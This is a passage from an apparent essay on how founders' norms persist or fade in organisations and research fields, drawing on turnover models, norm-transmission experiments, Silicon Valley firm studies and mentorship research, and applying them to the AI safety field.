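In the simple model, people with and without the trait leave at the same rate, which contradicts Harrison and Carroll's rule about alienation. If 5% of people with the trait and 20% of those without it leave each year, the long-run share of people with the trait rises from 46% to 61% in the original example, where 30% of recruits arrive with the trait and c is 0.5.

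Growth also affects the long-run share when departures are unequal. With the same departure rates but no growth, the share would settle at 86%. A field that isn't growing recruits only to replace the people it loses, so the loss of dissenters has a large effect on its membership. In a fast-growing field, new recruits outweigh that loss. The rule that growth changes only the speed therefore requires dissenters to be as likely to stay as anyone else.

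Leaders complicate the model further because newcomers don't learn equally from everyone. In *The dynamics of cultural influence networks*, Carroll and Harrison gave each pair of members its own strength of influence, which changed as the two became more or less alike culturally. The simulated networks still settled around a stable equilibrium as people came and went.

*Opinion Transmission in Organizations* (Rouchier, Tubaro and Emery, 2014) looks more closely at whom newcomers ask for advice. It starts from the Commercial Court of Paris, a five-century-old institution whose judges are elected businesspeople serving up to 14 years. Senior judges there held different views from junior ones. Each judge may have learned from experience which view was most useful, or newcomers may have gradually moved towards the opinions of those above them. An earlier simulation by Rouchier and Tubaro, in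 which judges influenced one another at random, fitted the court's records badly. Seniority and similarity of opinion both affected which colleagues the judges consulted.

The 2014 simulation therefore let members seek advice from experienced colleagues, from like-minded ones, or from people who were both. Newcomers were relatively open to influence at first and became less so over time. Rouchier and colleagues found that a shared opinion could persist after everyone who started it had left, depending on how members chose their advisers, how open newcomers were and how fast the membership turned over. This shows that social influence is enough to produce persistence, but not that it did so at the court. Rouchier and colleagues presented the model as a tool for building theory, and others would have to adapt the model before testing it.

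The simple model can include a rough version of the same idea. If newcomers learn only from a small group of leaders, 90% of whom always have the trait, the long-run share of members with the trait in the original example is 61.5%, compared with 46% when newcomers learn from all members equally. A founding trait could remain common as long as its supporters hold the senior posts. Once they retired and more typical members replaced them, the share would start to fall towards 46%, perhaps decades after the founding.

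The model also keeps c at 0.5 no matter how fast the field grows, although older members have less time for each newcomer when many join. If rapid growth lowered c to 0.2, the long-run share would drop to 35%.

The model also leaves out imprint decay, because members never change their minds after their first year. If 5% of existing believers gave up the belief each year, the original example would end at 39%. Recruitment could also change. In the economists' models of families, parents choose how much effort to put into passing on a trait. The founders of a field could similarly respond to dilution by paying for more courses and fellowships, which would raise r. But r can also rise because news about AI convinces more students before they join, and the formula gives the same result as if the founders' friends had recruited them.

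## Laboratory experiments on inherited group norms

In the simple model, a trait that newcomers can learn only from colleagues eventually disappears unless the learning is perfect. Psychologists have tested something close to this on a small scale. They bring together a few people who share a norm, have them repeat a task, and replace one member with a newcomer after each round. Each replacement counts as a generation, and after several generations none of the founders is left. Mesoudi and Whiten (2008), in *The multiple roles of cultural transmission experiments in understanding human cultural evolution*, call this the replacement method. When the experimenters plant the norm themselves, they know where it came from and can measure it in every generation, neither of which is possible for researchers studying a real field.

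### A false norm about a point of light

A person who looks at a small, stationary light in a completely dark room will usually see it move. This illusion, called the autokinetic effect, suits research on social influence because the person has nothing to measure the movement against. Muzafer Sherif used it in the 1930s. According to the encyclopedia entry *Autokinetic Effect*, people who judged the movement alone each settled on their own range, somewhere between one and ten inches. When they judged together, their estimates converged, and they kept to the group's standard when they later judged alone.

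The standard was also easy to move. Sherif (1937) printed a colleague's account of a session with a woman called Miss X, in which the colleague gave planted answers. When the colleague said 12 inches, Miss X first said 8, then gave estimates around 12. When the colleague dropped to 3 inches, Miss X lowered her estimates too, with some resistance. Sherif then told her that she was underestimating, and her estimates immediately rose.

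In 1961 Robert Jacobs and Donald Campbell tested how long such a norm would last without the people who started it. Most members of their first groups were confederates, people secretly working for the experimenters, who announced exaggerated distances aloud. The real participants went along with them. Jacobs and Campbell then replaced the confederates with new participants, and later replaced those participants too. The exaggeration gradually shrank. According to Mesoudi and Whiten's summary, significant traces of it remained for about four or five generations after the last confederate had left. After that, estimates tended to return to the level of groups that had never included a confederate.

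Suppose a group of four begins with three confederates. When the last confederate leaves, three of the four members have sat with at least one confederate, and three more replacements remove those members too. A norm that lasts four or five generations after the last confederate leaves has therefore outlived everyone who heard it from a confederate by only a generation or two. In AI safety this count hasn't started, because some of the field's founders still work in it.

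Jacobs and Campbell concluded that social influence alone could not sustain an arbitrary tradition against "continuous spontaneous innovation in a natural direction". They argued that any belief that does persist must have some value of its own. Their result fits the simple model, but the general conclusion is too strong. In the dark room, newcomers' own eyesight pulled them back towards a smaller estimate. Nobody can perceive the probability that AI will end human life, so a newcomer's own first guess may pull much less strongly against the group's.

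### Traditions that cost something

In 1971, Weick and Gilfillan gave some groups an easy strategy for a task and others a more complicated one. Newcomers learned the easy strategy and passed it on faithfully for many generations, but groups soon abandoned the complicated one. So a group can keep a convention imposed from outside as long as the convention works and is no harder to follow than the alternatives, since extra effort gives every newcomer a reason to look for something else.

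This suggests that the founding traits of AI safety that demand more of people will fade before those that demand little. A pledge to give away a tenth of one's income costs a lot every year, while stating a probability takes a few seconds. Among people who join the field only for the job, the pledge should be the first to disappear.

Baum, Richerson and colleagues varied the payoffs directly in *Cultural evolution in laboratory microsocieties including traditions of rule giving* (2004). Their 278 participants, students at the University of California, Davis, worked in groups of four. Every 12 minutes the longest-serving member left and a new one came in, for 10 to 15 generations. The group had to agree whether to solve an anagram printed on a red card or one on a blue card. A red anagram paid each member 10 cents. A blue one paid 25 cents, but the group then had to sit through a time-out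 of one, two or three minutes, depending on the session. Since an anagram took about a minute on average, a group that always chose the same colour could expect roughly these earnings per person in one generation:

| Time-out after a blue anagram | Always red | Always blue | What the six groups did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | $1.20 | $1.50 | Weak overall preference for blue, with much fluctuation |
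| 2 minutes | $1.20 | $1.00 | General preference for red, but two groups later swung towards blue |
| 3 minutes | $1.20 | $0.75 | Strong preference for red in every group by the fourth generation |

The advantage of the better colour was hard to notice because some anagrams took much longer than others. With the three-minute time-out, the advantage was large enough that all six groups developed the same habits, so their founders made little difference. With the shorter time-outs, groups in identical conditions developed different habits.

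Baum and colleagues also had observers classify what members told one another about the choice as accurate information, inaccurate information ("mythology"), or instructions about which colour to pick. Mesoudi and Whiten point out that experienced members used both accurate and inaccurate information to steer newcomers towards the better choice. A group can hand down a useful practice together with a wrong account of why it is useful. The same could be true of a research field, which is a reason for caution when its members explain their own habits to an interviewer.

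Traditions may also hold more firmly when people can't easily tell how well an alternative would work. In experiments by Caldwell and Millen, successive participants folded paper aeroplanes or built towers from spaghetti and modelling clay. The planes flew further and the towers grew taller over the generations, even though, as *Human Teaching and Cumulative Cultural Evolution* notes, each attempt came from a different person with the same amount of time. In another tower experiment, some builders had their towers measured immediately. Others knew theirs would be measured five minutes after they finished, following a deliberate test of stability, which made it harder to judge whether a new design would score well. When measurement was delayed, a tower's design more clearly showed which chain of builders it came from, and there was only very weak evidence that the towers improved over the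 generations.

Early AI safety resembled the delayed condition. Someone working on the mathematics of future AI systems in 2010 could expect to wait years to learn whether the work was useful, so copying an established researcher was reasonable. Researchers can now test many ideas on existing systems within days. If the tower result carries over, this faster feedback alone should have made inherited research agendas easier to abandon, at least where such tests are possible.

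### Personal views and official positions

In 1977 the sociologist Lynne Zucker repeated the moving-light experiment with different instructions. These presented an estimate to some participants as another person's view, and to others as the judgement of someone who held an office in an organisation. She wanted to know whether newcomers would adopt the judgement (transmission), keep it (maintenance) and hold on to it under pressure (resistance to change).

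According to Mesoudi and Whiten, emphasising the organisation made transmission significantly more faithful. Zucker (1987), in *Institutional Theories of Organization*, later drew on these experiments and other research to describe how practices that have become institutions pass easily to newcomers, last for long periods without further justification and strongly resist change. She attributed this to people experiencing such a practice as an external fact that isn't tied to any particular person. A newcomer can weigh a colleague's opinion about the light against their own, but an estimate that seems to be part of a job looks like the way the job is done, and it stays in place when the jobholder leaves.

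Small differences in how faithfully people pass on a norm have large effects over several generations. Suppose each person in a chain keeps 80% of the exaggeration they hear. About a third is left after five people and a tenth after ten. If each person keeps 95%, more than three-quarters is left after five people and 60% after ten. These percentages are invented, but they show that an office could make a norm last several times longer without making people perfectly obedient.

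Zucker thought that such norms could persist without punishment, and that penalties tend to weaken an institution because they imply that attractive alternatives exist. She expected a routine to become more firmly established the longer its history, the more explicitly an organisation had written it into rules, and the more other routines depended on it. A college that wants to replace grades with written comments, for example, needs graduate schools to accept the comments. By this reasoning, a funder that asks every applicant for a probability of success would preserve the founders' habit of explicit forecasting better than many enthusiasts who only recommend it.

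The experiments have other possible explanations, some of which Zucker listed herself. Participants may have assumed that someone in an official position knew more about the light, in which case they were making a sensible inference from limited information. They may also have expected disapproval if they disagreed. Mesoudi and Whiten suggest instead that the instructions worked by making people feel that they belonged to a group. They connect this to the theory that humans evolved "tribal social instincts", a readiness to cooperate with their own group and to be hostile towards outsiders.

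If norms persist because they are attached to formal positions, the habits of AI safety's founders could survive in job descriptions and grant forms even after most staff stop calling themselves effective altruists. But if norms depend on people feeling that they belong to a group, a decline in the use of that label would be an early sign that the habits were weakening too.

### What changes in transmission

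Replacement groups mostly measure how much of a norm survives, while linear transmission chains are better at showing how its content changes. A chain works like the children's game of whispering a message from player to player. *Experimental assessment of capacities for cumulative culture* contrasts the typical versions of the two designs. In a chain, information goes only forwards, each person learns from a single predecessor, and the generations don't overlap. In a replacement group, a newcomer learns from several people and can influence them in return.

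Frederic Bartlett used chains in 1932 to study memory. In some, English participants read Native American folk tales, recalled them and passed them on. The tales became shorter and lost most of their details, and supernatural events that made no sense to the participants disappeared or turned into something more familiar. In later chain experiments, reviewed by Mesoudi and Whiten, material also drifted towards gender stereotypes and other assumptions that participants already held.

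A founding belief could change in the same way without anyone rejecting it. The claim that AI could end human life is short and easy to remember, but the chain of assumptions that led the founders to it is not. Computer scientists who hear the claim may explain it by dangers they already know, such as software that fails in unexpected conditions. A survey that covered only the claim would then overstate how much they agreed with the founders.

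How a norm is passed on also affects whether it persists. Schotter and Sopher (2003) had successive pairs play a game in which both players earned money only if they chose the same option, but one option paid the first player more and the other paid the second player more. Partners couldn't talk to each other. When each generation received advice from the previous one, pairs agreed on the same option for long periods, with brief bursts of rapid change in between. When they saw only a record of earlier choices and payoffs, their behaviour kept fluctuating. This suggests that secondhand imprinting will be stronger when the founder of a new organisation has worked at an old one and heard its staff explain what they do than when the founder has only studied its output, which is closer to seeing the bare record.

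A more recent experiment, *When the City Speaks*, studied the language people use to give directions. Participants who received directions rich in a certain kind of spatial term used more such terms themselves, and they kept doing so when they switched between Barcelona and Manhattan. This resembles an imprint on a very small scale, since the habit persisted outside the setting where people picked it up. Yet there was only limited evidence of cumulative change across the generations, so strong copying between individuals doesn't necessarily produce a lasting tradition.

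### From the laboratory to a research field

The experiments isolate causes well. Baum and colleagues changed only the length of a time-out, which no historian of a field can do. But Mesoudi and Whiten note that none of the experiments in which groups improved over the generations, including those with anagrams and towers, compared the chain with one person working alone for the same total time. Inheritance might therefore explain less of the improvement than it seems to.

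The norms were also trivial, since no participant's career or moral outlook depended on how far a light seemed to move. Generations in Baum's experiment lasted 12 minutes and a group's entire history took two or three hours, so participants had no time to build a reputation on a norm or make friends who shared it. Such attachments would probably make a real founding trait last longer.

The pace of recruitment matters too. In a group of four with one replacement at a time, newcomers make up a quarter of each generation, close to the 28% in the model when the field grows by 25% a year. In a field that doubles every year, newcomers are the majority, so experiments that place one newcomer with three experienced members provide little evidence about it. Larger groups may also develop leaders who give older norms an advantage. Insko and colleagues (1980, 1983) saw this even in small groups, whose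 members made and traded paper models. As members came and went, some groups adopted a seniority rule that put the longest-serving member in charge.

Moving people between groups may lead to fewer new ideas. In 1955 Rose and Felton had groups interpret ink blots and moved some participants from group to group. Groups with a fixed membership produced significantly more new interpretations, perhaps because people who moved could repeat what they had said elsewhere. Researchers who change jobs within AI safety might likewise spread its existing ideas more than they add new ones, although research problems, unlike ink blots, may well have correct answers.

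Most importantly, newcomers in replacement experiments join whichever group the experimenter assigns them to, and they can't leave if they dislike its norms. Gürerk and colleagues (2006) let people choose between two groups in a game where players decide how much to contribute to a common fund. Only one group allowed members to punish those who contributed nothing. About a third of players initially chose that group, but by the end nearly everyone had joined it. A norm can evidently spread because people move to the group that has it, even if most of them didn't want it at first.

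Organisations can also choose their newcomers. Zucker describes a 1987 study of law firms by Pamela Tolbert, who recorded how often firms reviewed new lawyers and whether they offered special training. Firms that hired more of their recruits from the law school their older associates had attended relied significantly less on such formal socialisation, presumably because these recruits already knew much of what the firm would otherwise have had to teach them. Experiments that assign participants to groups leave out this kind of selection, so they probably underestimate how long a norm can last in a field that recruits through its members' networks.

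## Long-term studies of companies and their founders

In a company, unlike a laboratory group, managers choose whom to hire, staff resign, and a new chief executive may replace the founder. Researchers cannot set a company's founding conditions, so the next best method is to follow many young companies and compare them.

James Baron and Michael Hannan of Stanford University began such a study, the Stanford Project on Emerging Companies, in 1994, and M. Diane Burton worked on it with them. *The Road Taken* (Baron, Burton and Hannan, 1996) explains that they wanted young technology firms from one region, California's Silicon Valley, so that all of them would face much the same labour market. Each firm needed at least ten employees, because smaller firms have little use for formal personnel rules. It also had to be no more than about ten years old, because the researchers doubted that founders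 could remember much further back. The typical firm was six years old. The 173 firms that took part made computers, software, telecommunications equipment, semiconductors, and medical or biological products.

### The founders' blueprints

Business and doctoral students interviewed a founder of each firm for about an hour, and also spoke to the current chief executive and to whoever handled personnel. The students asked founders whether they had started with "an organizational model or blueprint in mind". Among the first 100 firms, about two-thirds of founders could describe one, and almost half described it very clearly. Others rejected the idea. One said a start-up should succeed first and work out its model afterwards.

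The founders' answers differed mainly on what would keep people at the firm, how to control their work, and whom to hire. One founder, who had learned from Hewlett-Packard, wanted the firm to feel like a family and recalled Bill Hewlett flipping hamburgers at the company picnic. Another summed up his model as "you work, you get paid". Answers on the three issues could combine in 36 ways, but most founders' answers fit a few combinations. *Labor Pains* (Baron, Hannan and Burton, 2001) distinguishes five, which it calls blueprints.

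| Blueprint | What keeps staff | How the firm controls work | Whom it hires | Founders who had it | Share of these firms that still had it when visited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Challenging work | Colleagues and shared culture | People with the skills for a task | 50 | 52% |
| Commitment | A family-like bond | Colleagues and shared culture | People who fit in | 21 | 71% |
| Star | Challenging work | Professional standards, with much autonomy | People with exceptional long-term potential | 15 | 53% |
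| Autocracy | Money | The boss's direct supervision | People with the skills for a task | 10 | 40% |
| Bureaucracy | Challenging work | Formal rules | People with the skills for a task | 9 | 67% |

These counts include founders who differed from a blueprint on only one point. Another 48 founders fitted none of the five. The engineering blueprint was the most common partly because the researchers counted an answer as engineering whenever the founder didn't clearly favour something else.

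Founders drew on existing examples for these models. The star blueprint resembles academic science, where many biotechnology founders had worked, and the legend of Hewlett-Packard strongly influenced the commitment blueprint. Much of what a founder imprints on a firm may therefore come from elsewhere.

### What the blueprints predicted

Firms with a dozen employees tend to manage them in similar ways whatever their founders believe, so Baron, Burton and Hannan expected the effects of the founders' blueprints to appear later, as the firms grew and had to put their policies in writing. As they expected, a founder's blueprint helped to predict which personnel policies and documents a firm adopted, when it adopted them, and how soon it appointed its first full-time personnel manager.

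In *Building the iron cage*, Baron, Hannan and Burton (1999) found that firms whose founders had a bureaucratic blueprint later relied more heavily on managers and administrators than firms founded on commitment. The size of the administration at the time of the visit was strongly related to the founder's blueprint but unrelated to the current chief executive's. A firm that started with 25% more women later had only about 80% as much management, which suggests that early employees have a lasting influence separate from the founder's.

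The comparison with the chief executive also helps with an obvious weakness of the project. Founders were describing intentions from years before, and they might have adjusted their memories to suit the present firm. If they had, the chief executives' descriptions of the present should have matched the firm at least as well as the founders' memories did, but they didn't. Some founders also admitted that their original ideas had been naive, which one wouldn't expect from people trying to make the past look better.

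That argument seems fairly good to me as far as memory goes, but it leaves a duller explanation open.

A chief executive who arrived last year has inherited the company's managers and may need several years to change their number. The founder's blueprint could predict that number better than the current chief executive's simply because staffing changes slowly, and the difference might be gone a decade later. The firms were too young to show whether it would last. A founder still ran 44% of those that supplied figures on staff turnover, so in many cases the person who had set the pattern was still there to enforce it.

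Survivorship may also make founders' ideas look more durable than they were, since firms with unworkable blueprints could have closed before the interviews.

### When firms changed their blueprint

The blueprints leaders had in mind changed more readily than the administration did. Among firms where a founder was still chief executive, 57% had kept the original blueprint on all three points, compared with 23% of firms where someone else was in charge. In the second group, 40% had changed at least two points. A firm can apparently keep a structure based on its founder's ideas after its leaders have stopped holding those ideas. In a research field, too, people's stated beliefs and their organisations' habits may need to be measured separately.

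Baron and colleagues used staff turnover to test whether abandoning a blueprint disrupted a firm. Annual turnover at the 101 firms in their data averaged about 13% from 1991 to 1995. Because a few firms had very high rates, they analysed the square root of the rate. In their simplest regression, the square root was 2.594 for a firm that had kept its founder's blueprint, and 0.66 higher for each point on which the blueprint had changed.

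| Points changed | Predicted square root | Implied yearly turnover |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.59 | 7% |
| 1 | 3.25 | 11% |
| 2 | 3.91 | 15% |
| 3 | 4.57 | 21% |

*Labor Pains* puts the gap between the extremes at about 4 percentage points because it squares the difference between the two square roots. Squaring each root first and then subtracting gives about 14 points. After four years, annual turnover of 7% leaves three-quarters of the staff in place, while 21% leaves about two-fifths.

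Turnover was also higher in years when the chief executive changed, but this link was no longer significant once Baron and colleagues controlled for changes of blueprint. Staff apparently minded a new chief executive mainly when the newcomer changed how the firm was run.

Long-serving employees seem to have been the most likely to leave when a firm's blueprint changed. For each element of the blueprint that had changed, the share of staff with at least five years' service was almost five percentage points lower, and the share hired in the past six months was about five points higher, even after allowing for recent turnover. The opposite pattern was also possible, because newcomers might have joined expecting the old culture and left when they didn't find it. Baron and colleagues treated the tenure result as exploratory because they had data on length of service at only one point in time and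 no record of who left.

The direction of the change mattered. Firms that moved to bureaucracy or autocracy generally lost more people, and the move was easier from an engineering blueprint than from a star one. About a quarter of the firms founded on the engineering blueprint had become bureaucratic, while none of those founded on commitment had. But some of these comparisons rest on hardly any evidence, since the estimates for star firms that became bureaucratic and for firms that left bureaucracy each come from a single company.

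Higher turnover, in turn, went with slower revenue growth among the 54 firms with complete figures. In *Organizational identities and the hazard of change* (2006), Hannan, Baron and colleagues then examined firms' survival, initial public offerings and later market value. They argued that changing a firm's blueprint would destabilise it more than replacing its founder with an outsider, because the blueprint is more closely tied to the firm's identity. In an account by the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2007), Hannan says that bureaucratic and autocratic models work better as a company grows, but that moving to them from a star or commitment blueprint "proves to be dangerous".

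Cause and effect are difficult to separate here. Baron and colleagues didn't know exactly when each blueprint had changed, so high turnover may sometimes have come first. Founders and chief executives also told them that firms had tightened control under pressure from investors, particularly when money was short, and the shortage itself could make a firm lose staff or fail. The researchers controlled for large job cuts, and then for lawsuits, heavy losses and similar trouble, and the link between changed blueprints and turnover remained. In the interviews, people often described a change of culture as divisive, but nobody mentioned changing it because too many staff were leaving.

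In Harrison and Carroll's simulation, the departure of misfits protects the original culture. If veterans do leave when the culture changes, the same tendency can preserve a founding culture for years and then speed up its decline, because the veterans become the misfits once leaders change direction. In the simple model of a growing field, the share of people with a founding trait settled at 61% when people without it were four times as likely to leave as people with it. Swapping the two departure rates lowers the long-run share to 32%.

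### Posts, parent firms and old skills

Imprints can also form around a single job within a firm. When a start-up creates a post, such as head of marketing, the first person to hold it shapes what colleagues expect of the job. If that person had an unusual background for the role, their successors tended to leave sooner. Turnover was lowest among people who had the usual background for the job and also resembled its first holder. People who resembled the first holder had lower turnover even when their background was unusual for such a job elsewhere, so the firm's own history affected turnover more than the norms of the profession did.

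An AI safety institute might have the same difficulty if its first head of operations were a philosopher. Colleagues could get used to someone who joined in their research debates, and an experienced administrator hired later might find the job oddly defined and leave. The institute would then seem unable to keep professional managers, although nobody had decided against having them.

Founders also carry habits from one firm to another. In *Organizational Genealogies and the Persistence of Gender Inequality*, Phillips (2005) studied Silicon Valley law firms whose founders had left other firms. Founders were more likely to promote women if their previous firm had a history of women in leading positions, and less likely if women had held subordinate positions there.

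This is close to secondhand imprinting, so it bears on AI safety more directly than most company research. But lawyers choose where to work, and someone who cared about promoting women may have joined a firm that already did so. The parent firm would then have attracted people with that attitude rather than instilled it in them.

Christopher Marquis and Zhi Huang studied American banks that developed an early skill at running scattered branches and later used it to buy other banks. Managing a distant branch and absorbing a distant bank require some of the same abilities, so the old skill became useful in a way the banks' founders had no reason to plan for. This kind of reuse, called exaptation, is easy to overlook in a study that only counts old practices, because buying other banks doesn't look like an inherited practice.

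### Old imprints with new functions

Statistics on hundreds of firms can show that a trait lasted, but rarely how people maintained it. *Imprinting beyond the founding phase*, an ethnography of a social venture, describes how staff maintained the founders' imprint after the founders left, while new leaders altered it. People could make a change acceptable by linking it to what the founders had wanted. An appeal to founding ideals is therefore weak evidence that an organisation still does what its founders did, since members may be using it to justify a change.

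The German optical firm Carl Zeiss has a much longer history. Zeiss opened his workshop in Jena in 1846 and insisted on precision from the start, inspecting instruments on the shop floor himself. He also wanted to calculate microscope lenses in advance instead of designing them by trial and error, but the necessary theory didn't exist. He asked the mathematician F. W. Barfuß to work it out, who died in 1854 without succeeding. Zeiss tried again with Ernst Abbe, a physicist at the university, who joined the firm in 1866 and had a working theory by 1872.

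Between then and 1889 the firm grew from fewer than 40 employees to more than 350, and specialists replaced craftsmen who had each built whole instruments. Abbe divided the work according to the two founding ideas. Some people calculated lenses, others drew the designs, and others measured parts for accuracy. Abbe himself did calculations, reorganised production and ran the business, and even trivial matters still came to his desk shortly before he retired.

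Abbe's way of working then became a model for other people's jobs. Guidelines from 1910 expected department heads to be scientists who also oversaw manufacturing and marketing. The firm had been using scientific design for decades and no longer needed such people to introduce it, but their broad role now helped coordinate departments in a large company.

In 1945 the American army took 77 of the most important staff west before Soviet forces occupied Jena. The firm had lost its patent documents, technical drawings and many employees, and the group that went west had to set up a new company from scratch. Its department heads were again responsible for research, product planning, development and sales.

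The move separates things that normally stay together and could each carry an imprint. The buildings and drawings were gone and the economy around the firm had changed, so much of the imprint must have survived through people's memory of how to organise the work. The founders' ideas had become habits through teaching, personal example, written rules and early decisions about jobs. A research field has most of these means too, since its senior researchers teach, set an example and decide what the first posts in a new organisation will be.

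Zeiss is an extreme case, and historians have studied it partly because its habits lasted so long. Precision and scientific design were useful to a maker of microscopes, which is enough to explain why they survived. Its managers' broad jobs are better evidence of an imprint, because a successful optical company could easily have divided the work among several people.

### Founders' influence and founders' choices

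Founders choose a market as well as a blueprint, and the market may be what shapes the firm. In the Stanford sample, 42.3% of firms in medical technology and research started with a star blueprint, compared with 1.6% of firms in other industries. Biotechnology companies need accomplished scientists, who expect autonomy wherever they work. If these companies still give their scientists autonomy ten years later, the founder's ideas may have had little to do with it, because any founder in that market might have done the same.

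Statistical methods only partly solve this. When researchers have several years of data on each firm, they often compare a firm only with itself at other times. This removes the influence of everything about the firm that stays the same, including features nobody measured. But a firm's founding never changes, so the method removes the founder's influence as well. Baron and colleagues therefore had to compare different firms, allowing for size, age, industry and other recorded differences. A difference they didn't record, such as how talented the first engineers were, could still be mistaken for an effect of the blueprint.

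The choice of staff is even harder to disentangle, because it is part of the blueprint. Burton points out that a new venture's success may depend at least as much on recruiting suitable people and organising them well as on its products or finances. A founder who hires for fit will probably get a workforce that values fit. This counts as the founder's influence if the founder could just as easily have hired other people, but if only like-minded people were willing to join a risky new venture, the selection was due to the labour market. AI safety's founders were in roughly the second position around 2000, when few people outside their circles took the subject seriously.

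The company results are suggestive at best for a research field as a whole, because a field has no chief executive to announce a new blueprint or dismiss those who refuse it. A large funder can stop paying for one kind of work, but researchers who disagree may find other donors or move to a university or a company.

The blueprints are easier to apply to AI safety organisations. When an early AI safety organisation recruited people who already shared its founders' concerns, it was hiring for fit, as commitment firms did. Russell's centre at Berkeley drew on academic science, the model for the star blueprint. Silicon Valley firms kept the commitment blueprint more often than any other, so the early organisations that hired for fit might hold on to their culture more firmly than the academic ones. This is only a hypothesis, because the sample included just 21 commitment firms and they might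 have differed for other reasons.

Departures also affect a field differently from a single firm. A firm permanently loses someone who carried its old culture when an engineer quits because it has become bureaucratic, but a researcher who leaves an AI safety organisation for the same reason can join or start another and remain in the field. Veterans who dislike professionalisation could therefore gather in a few organisations where the founding culture stays strong, even as it becomes rarer elsewhere. A survey that reported only an average for the whole field would not show this difference between organisations.

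## Studies of scientists' mentors and of fields after a leader's death

A company's founder and staff choose each other, so their shared outlook may come more from that choice than from anything that happened at work. Academic science gives researchers better ways to separate choice from influence. A young biologist picks a laboratory for a few particular reasons, then meets attitudes there that played no part in the decision. And when a leading scientist dies in mid-career, neither followers nor rivals have chosen the timing.

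### What young scientists take from their advisers

After a doctorate, many scientists spend a few years as postdoctoral researchers (postdocs) in an established adviser's laboratory before they start their own. *Social Influence Given (Partially) Deliberate Matching* (Liu, Stuart and Azoulay, 2017) examined whether academic biomedical scientists picked up their advisers' attitude to commercial science. It measured this attitude by patents, since a scientist who patents a discovery usually hopes someone will make money from it.

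Postdocs chose their advisers mainly by research topic and location, not by whether the advisers patented, yet those whose advisers patented were more likely to patent later. Liu and colleagues call this partially deliberate matching, in which two people pair up over the few things that matter most for the relationship and are then exposed to each other's remaining habits and views. A shared readiness to patent is better evidence of influence than a shared research topic, which probably interested the postdoc already.

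Research topic could still skew the results, because work on some topics leads to patents under any adviser. Liu and colleagues therefore used a version of propensity scoring, which estimates from the records how likely each person was to end up with a patenting adviser and gives more weight to people whose kind of adviser was unlikely for them.

| Research topic | Postdocs with a patenting adviser | How many later patent | Postdocs with another adviser | How many later patent |
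|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antibodies | 80 | 40 (50%) | 20 | 8 (40%) |
| Basic cell biology | 20 | 4 (20%) | 80 | 8 (10%) |

Altogether, 44 of the 100 postdocs with patenting advisers later patent, compared with 16 of the other 100. The gap is 28 percentage points, but within each topic it is only 10. To remove the effect of topic, the method counts each of the 20 antibody postdocs with a non-patenting adviser five times and each of the other 80 antibody postdocs 1.25 times. In cell biology, it counts each postdoc with a patenting adviser five times and each of the others 1.25 times. After this weighting, 35% of postdocs with patenting advisers later patent, compared with 25% of the others, so the gap is 10 points, as it is within each topic.

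Weighting can't correct for anything the records leave out, such as a postdoc's private wish to start a company. Liu and colleagues added a second correction for these hidden differences. It requires a factor that affects which adviser a scientist gets but doesn't otherwise affect later patenting, and such factors are hard to find. For instance, a partner's job in Boston might determine where a postdoc works, but Boston also has many biotechnology companies that could encourage patenting for years afterwards.

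Random assignment avoids the difficulty. In *Social Influence in Career Choice*, Eesley and Wang studied an entrepreneurship class that randomly assigned each student a mentor who either was or wasn't an entrepreneur. Those mentored by entrepreneurs were more likely to choose entrepreneurial careers, especially if their parents weren't entrepreneurs. Students whose parents were entrepreneurs may have already learned from them what such a mentor could teach.

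In AI safety, a doctoral student might choose Russell's centre because she wants to work on value alignment and live in Berkeley, and pick up the habit of stating probabilities without having sought it. The case for a mentor's influence is much weaker for the belief that AI could end human life, since many people apply to AI safety organisations because they already hold it. Mentors are therefore most plausible as the source of founding traits that applicants don't think to ask about.

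A mentor's influence may also weaken with age. In *The Longevity of Innovation*, Lin, Risha and colleagues (2026) compared how readily 87,840 scientists and their main advisers moved between fields. They measured this with an exponent, β: the number of fields a scientist has worked in grows roughly as the number of papers raised to the power β. The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon had a β of 0.72, so each time his number of papers doubled, his number of fields grew by about 65%. The physicist Giovanni Abbiendi had a β of 0.23, which corresponds to growth of about 17% per doubling.

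Scientists tended to resemble their advisers in β. The resemblance was slightly weaker for an adviser's later trainees and for pairs whose careers had started further apart. Lin and colleagues interpret this as transmission through mentorship, but students with wide interests may look for advisers whose interests are also wide.

Generalists tended to train generalists, but the share of generalists among new scientists still fell over the twentieth century in all ten disciplines that Lin and colleagues examined. Specialists published more papers each year, and universities and funders largely reward specialisation. A founder of AI safety could likewise pass a habit to every student and still see it become rare if the field's newer employers wanted something else.

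Mentors are only one part of a newcomer's surroundings. In *Remembrance of Things Past*, Tilcsik (2012) criticized research on individual imprinting for concentrating on early mentors and coworkers. In two professional service firms, he studied how plentiful resources were when people joined and where they first stood in the network of working relationships. He found that these conditions later helped or hindered people depending on how well the resulting imprint fitted their current situation. By that reasoning, a researcher who learned to work at an AI safety institute with three salaried colleagues may have habits poorly suited to a large, well-funded laboratory.

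### Fields that lost a leader

The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth triumphs because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up familiar with it. Tests of this idea on scientific revolutions have given it little support, since older scientists accepted revolutionary ideas about as readily as younger ones. The philosopher Kevin Zollman, interviewed for Undark's *Do the Deaths of Top Scientists Make Way for New Growth?* (2019), suggested that people whose papers get rejected find it comforting to imagine "some evildoer behind the scenes".

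Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, tested whether a subtler version of Planck's idea holds in ordinary research. They began with 12,935 eminent life scientists, or "stars", chosen for their grants, citations, patents, prizes or membership of a national academy. Of these, 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while still publishing or holding grants. Their median age at death was 61, and about 41% died suddenly.

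Azoulay and colleagues then had to define each star's field without using collaboration or citation, because they wanted to measure changes in both. They took the papers from a star's last five years on which the star was last author, the position life scientists reserve for the head of the laboratory. For each one, an algorithm from PubMed, the American database of medical research, found papers with similar keywords, titles and abstracts. It returned 72 related articles for a 1998 paper by the biologist Ira Herskowitz on how yeast forms spores. They counted each cluster as a subfield, which gave 3,076 subfields for the 452 stars.

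Subfields rise and decline whether or not a leading scientist dies, so each one needed a comparison. Azoulay and colleagues matched each deceased star's paper with papers by living stars of similar age that appeared in the same journal and year and had about as many authors and citations. This gave 31,142 comparison subfields. One match for Herskowitz's paper was a study of hepatitis C by the biophysicist Alan Perelson, who had earned his doctorate within a year of Herskowitz.

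They then measured how much output changed after a death, relative to the comparison subfields over the same years. Suppose papers by people who had never published with the star fall from 10 a year to 8 in the comparison subfields, but only to 8.7 in subfields where the star died. That counts as an increase of about 9%, even though output fell. In the actual data, activity in both groups peaked about two years before the death and then declined, but non-collaborators' output declined more slowly in the subfields that had lost a star.

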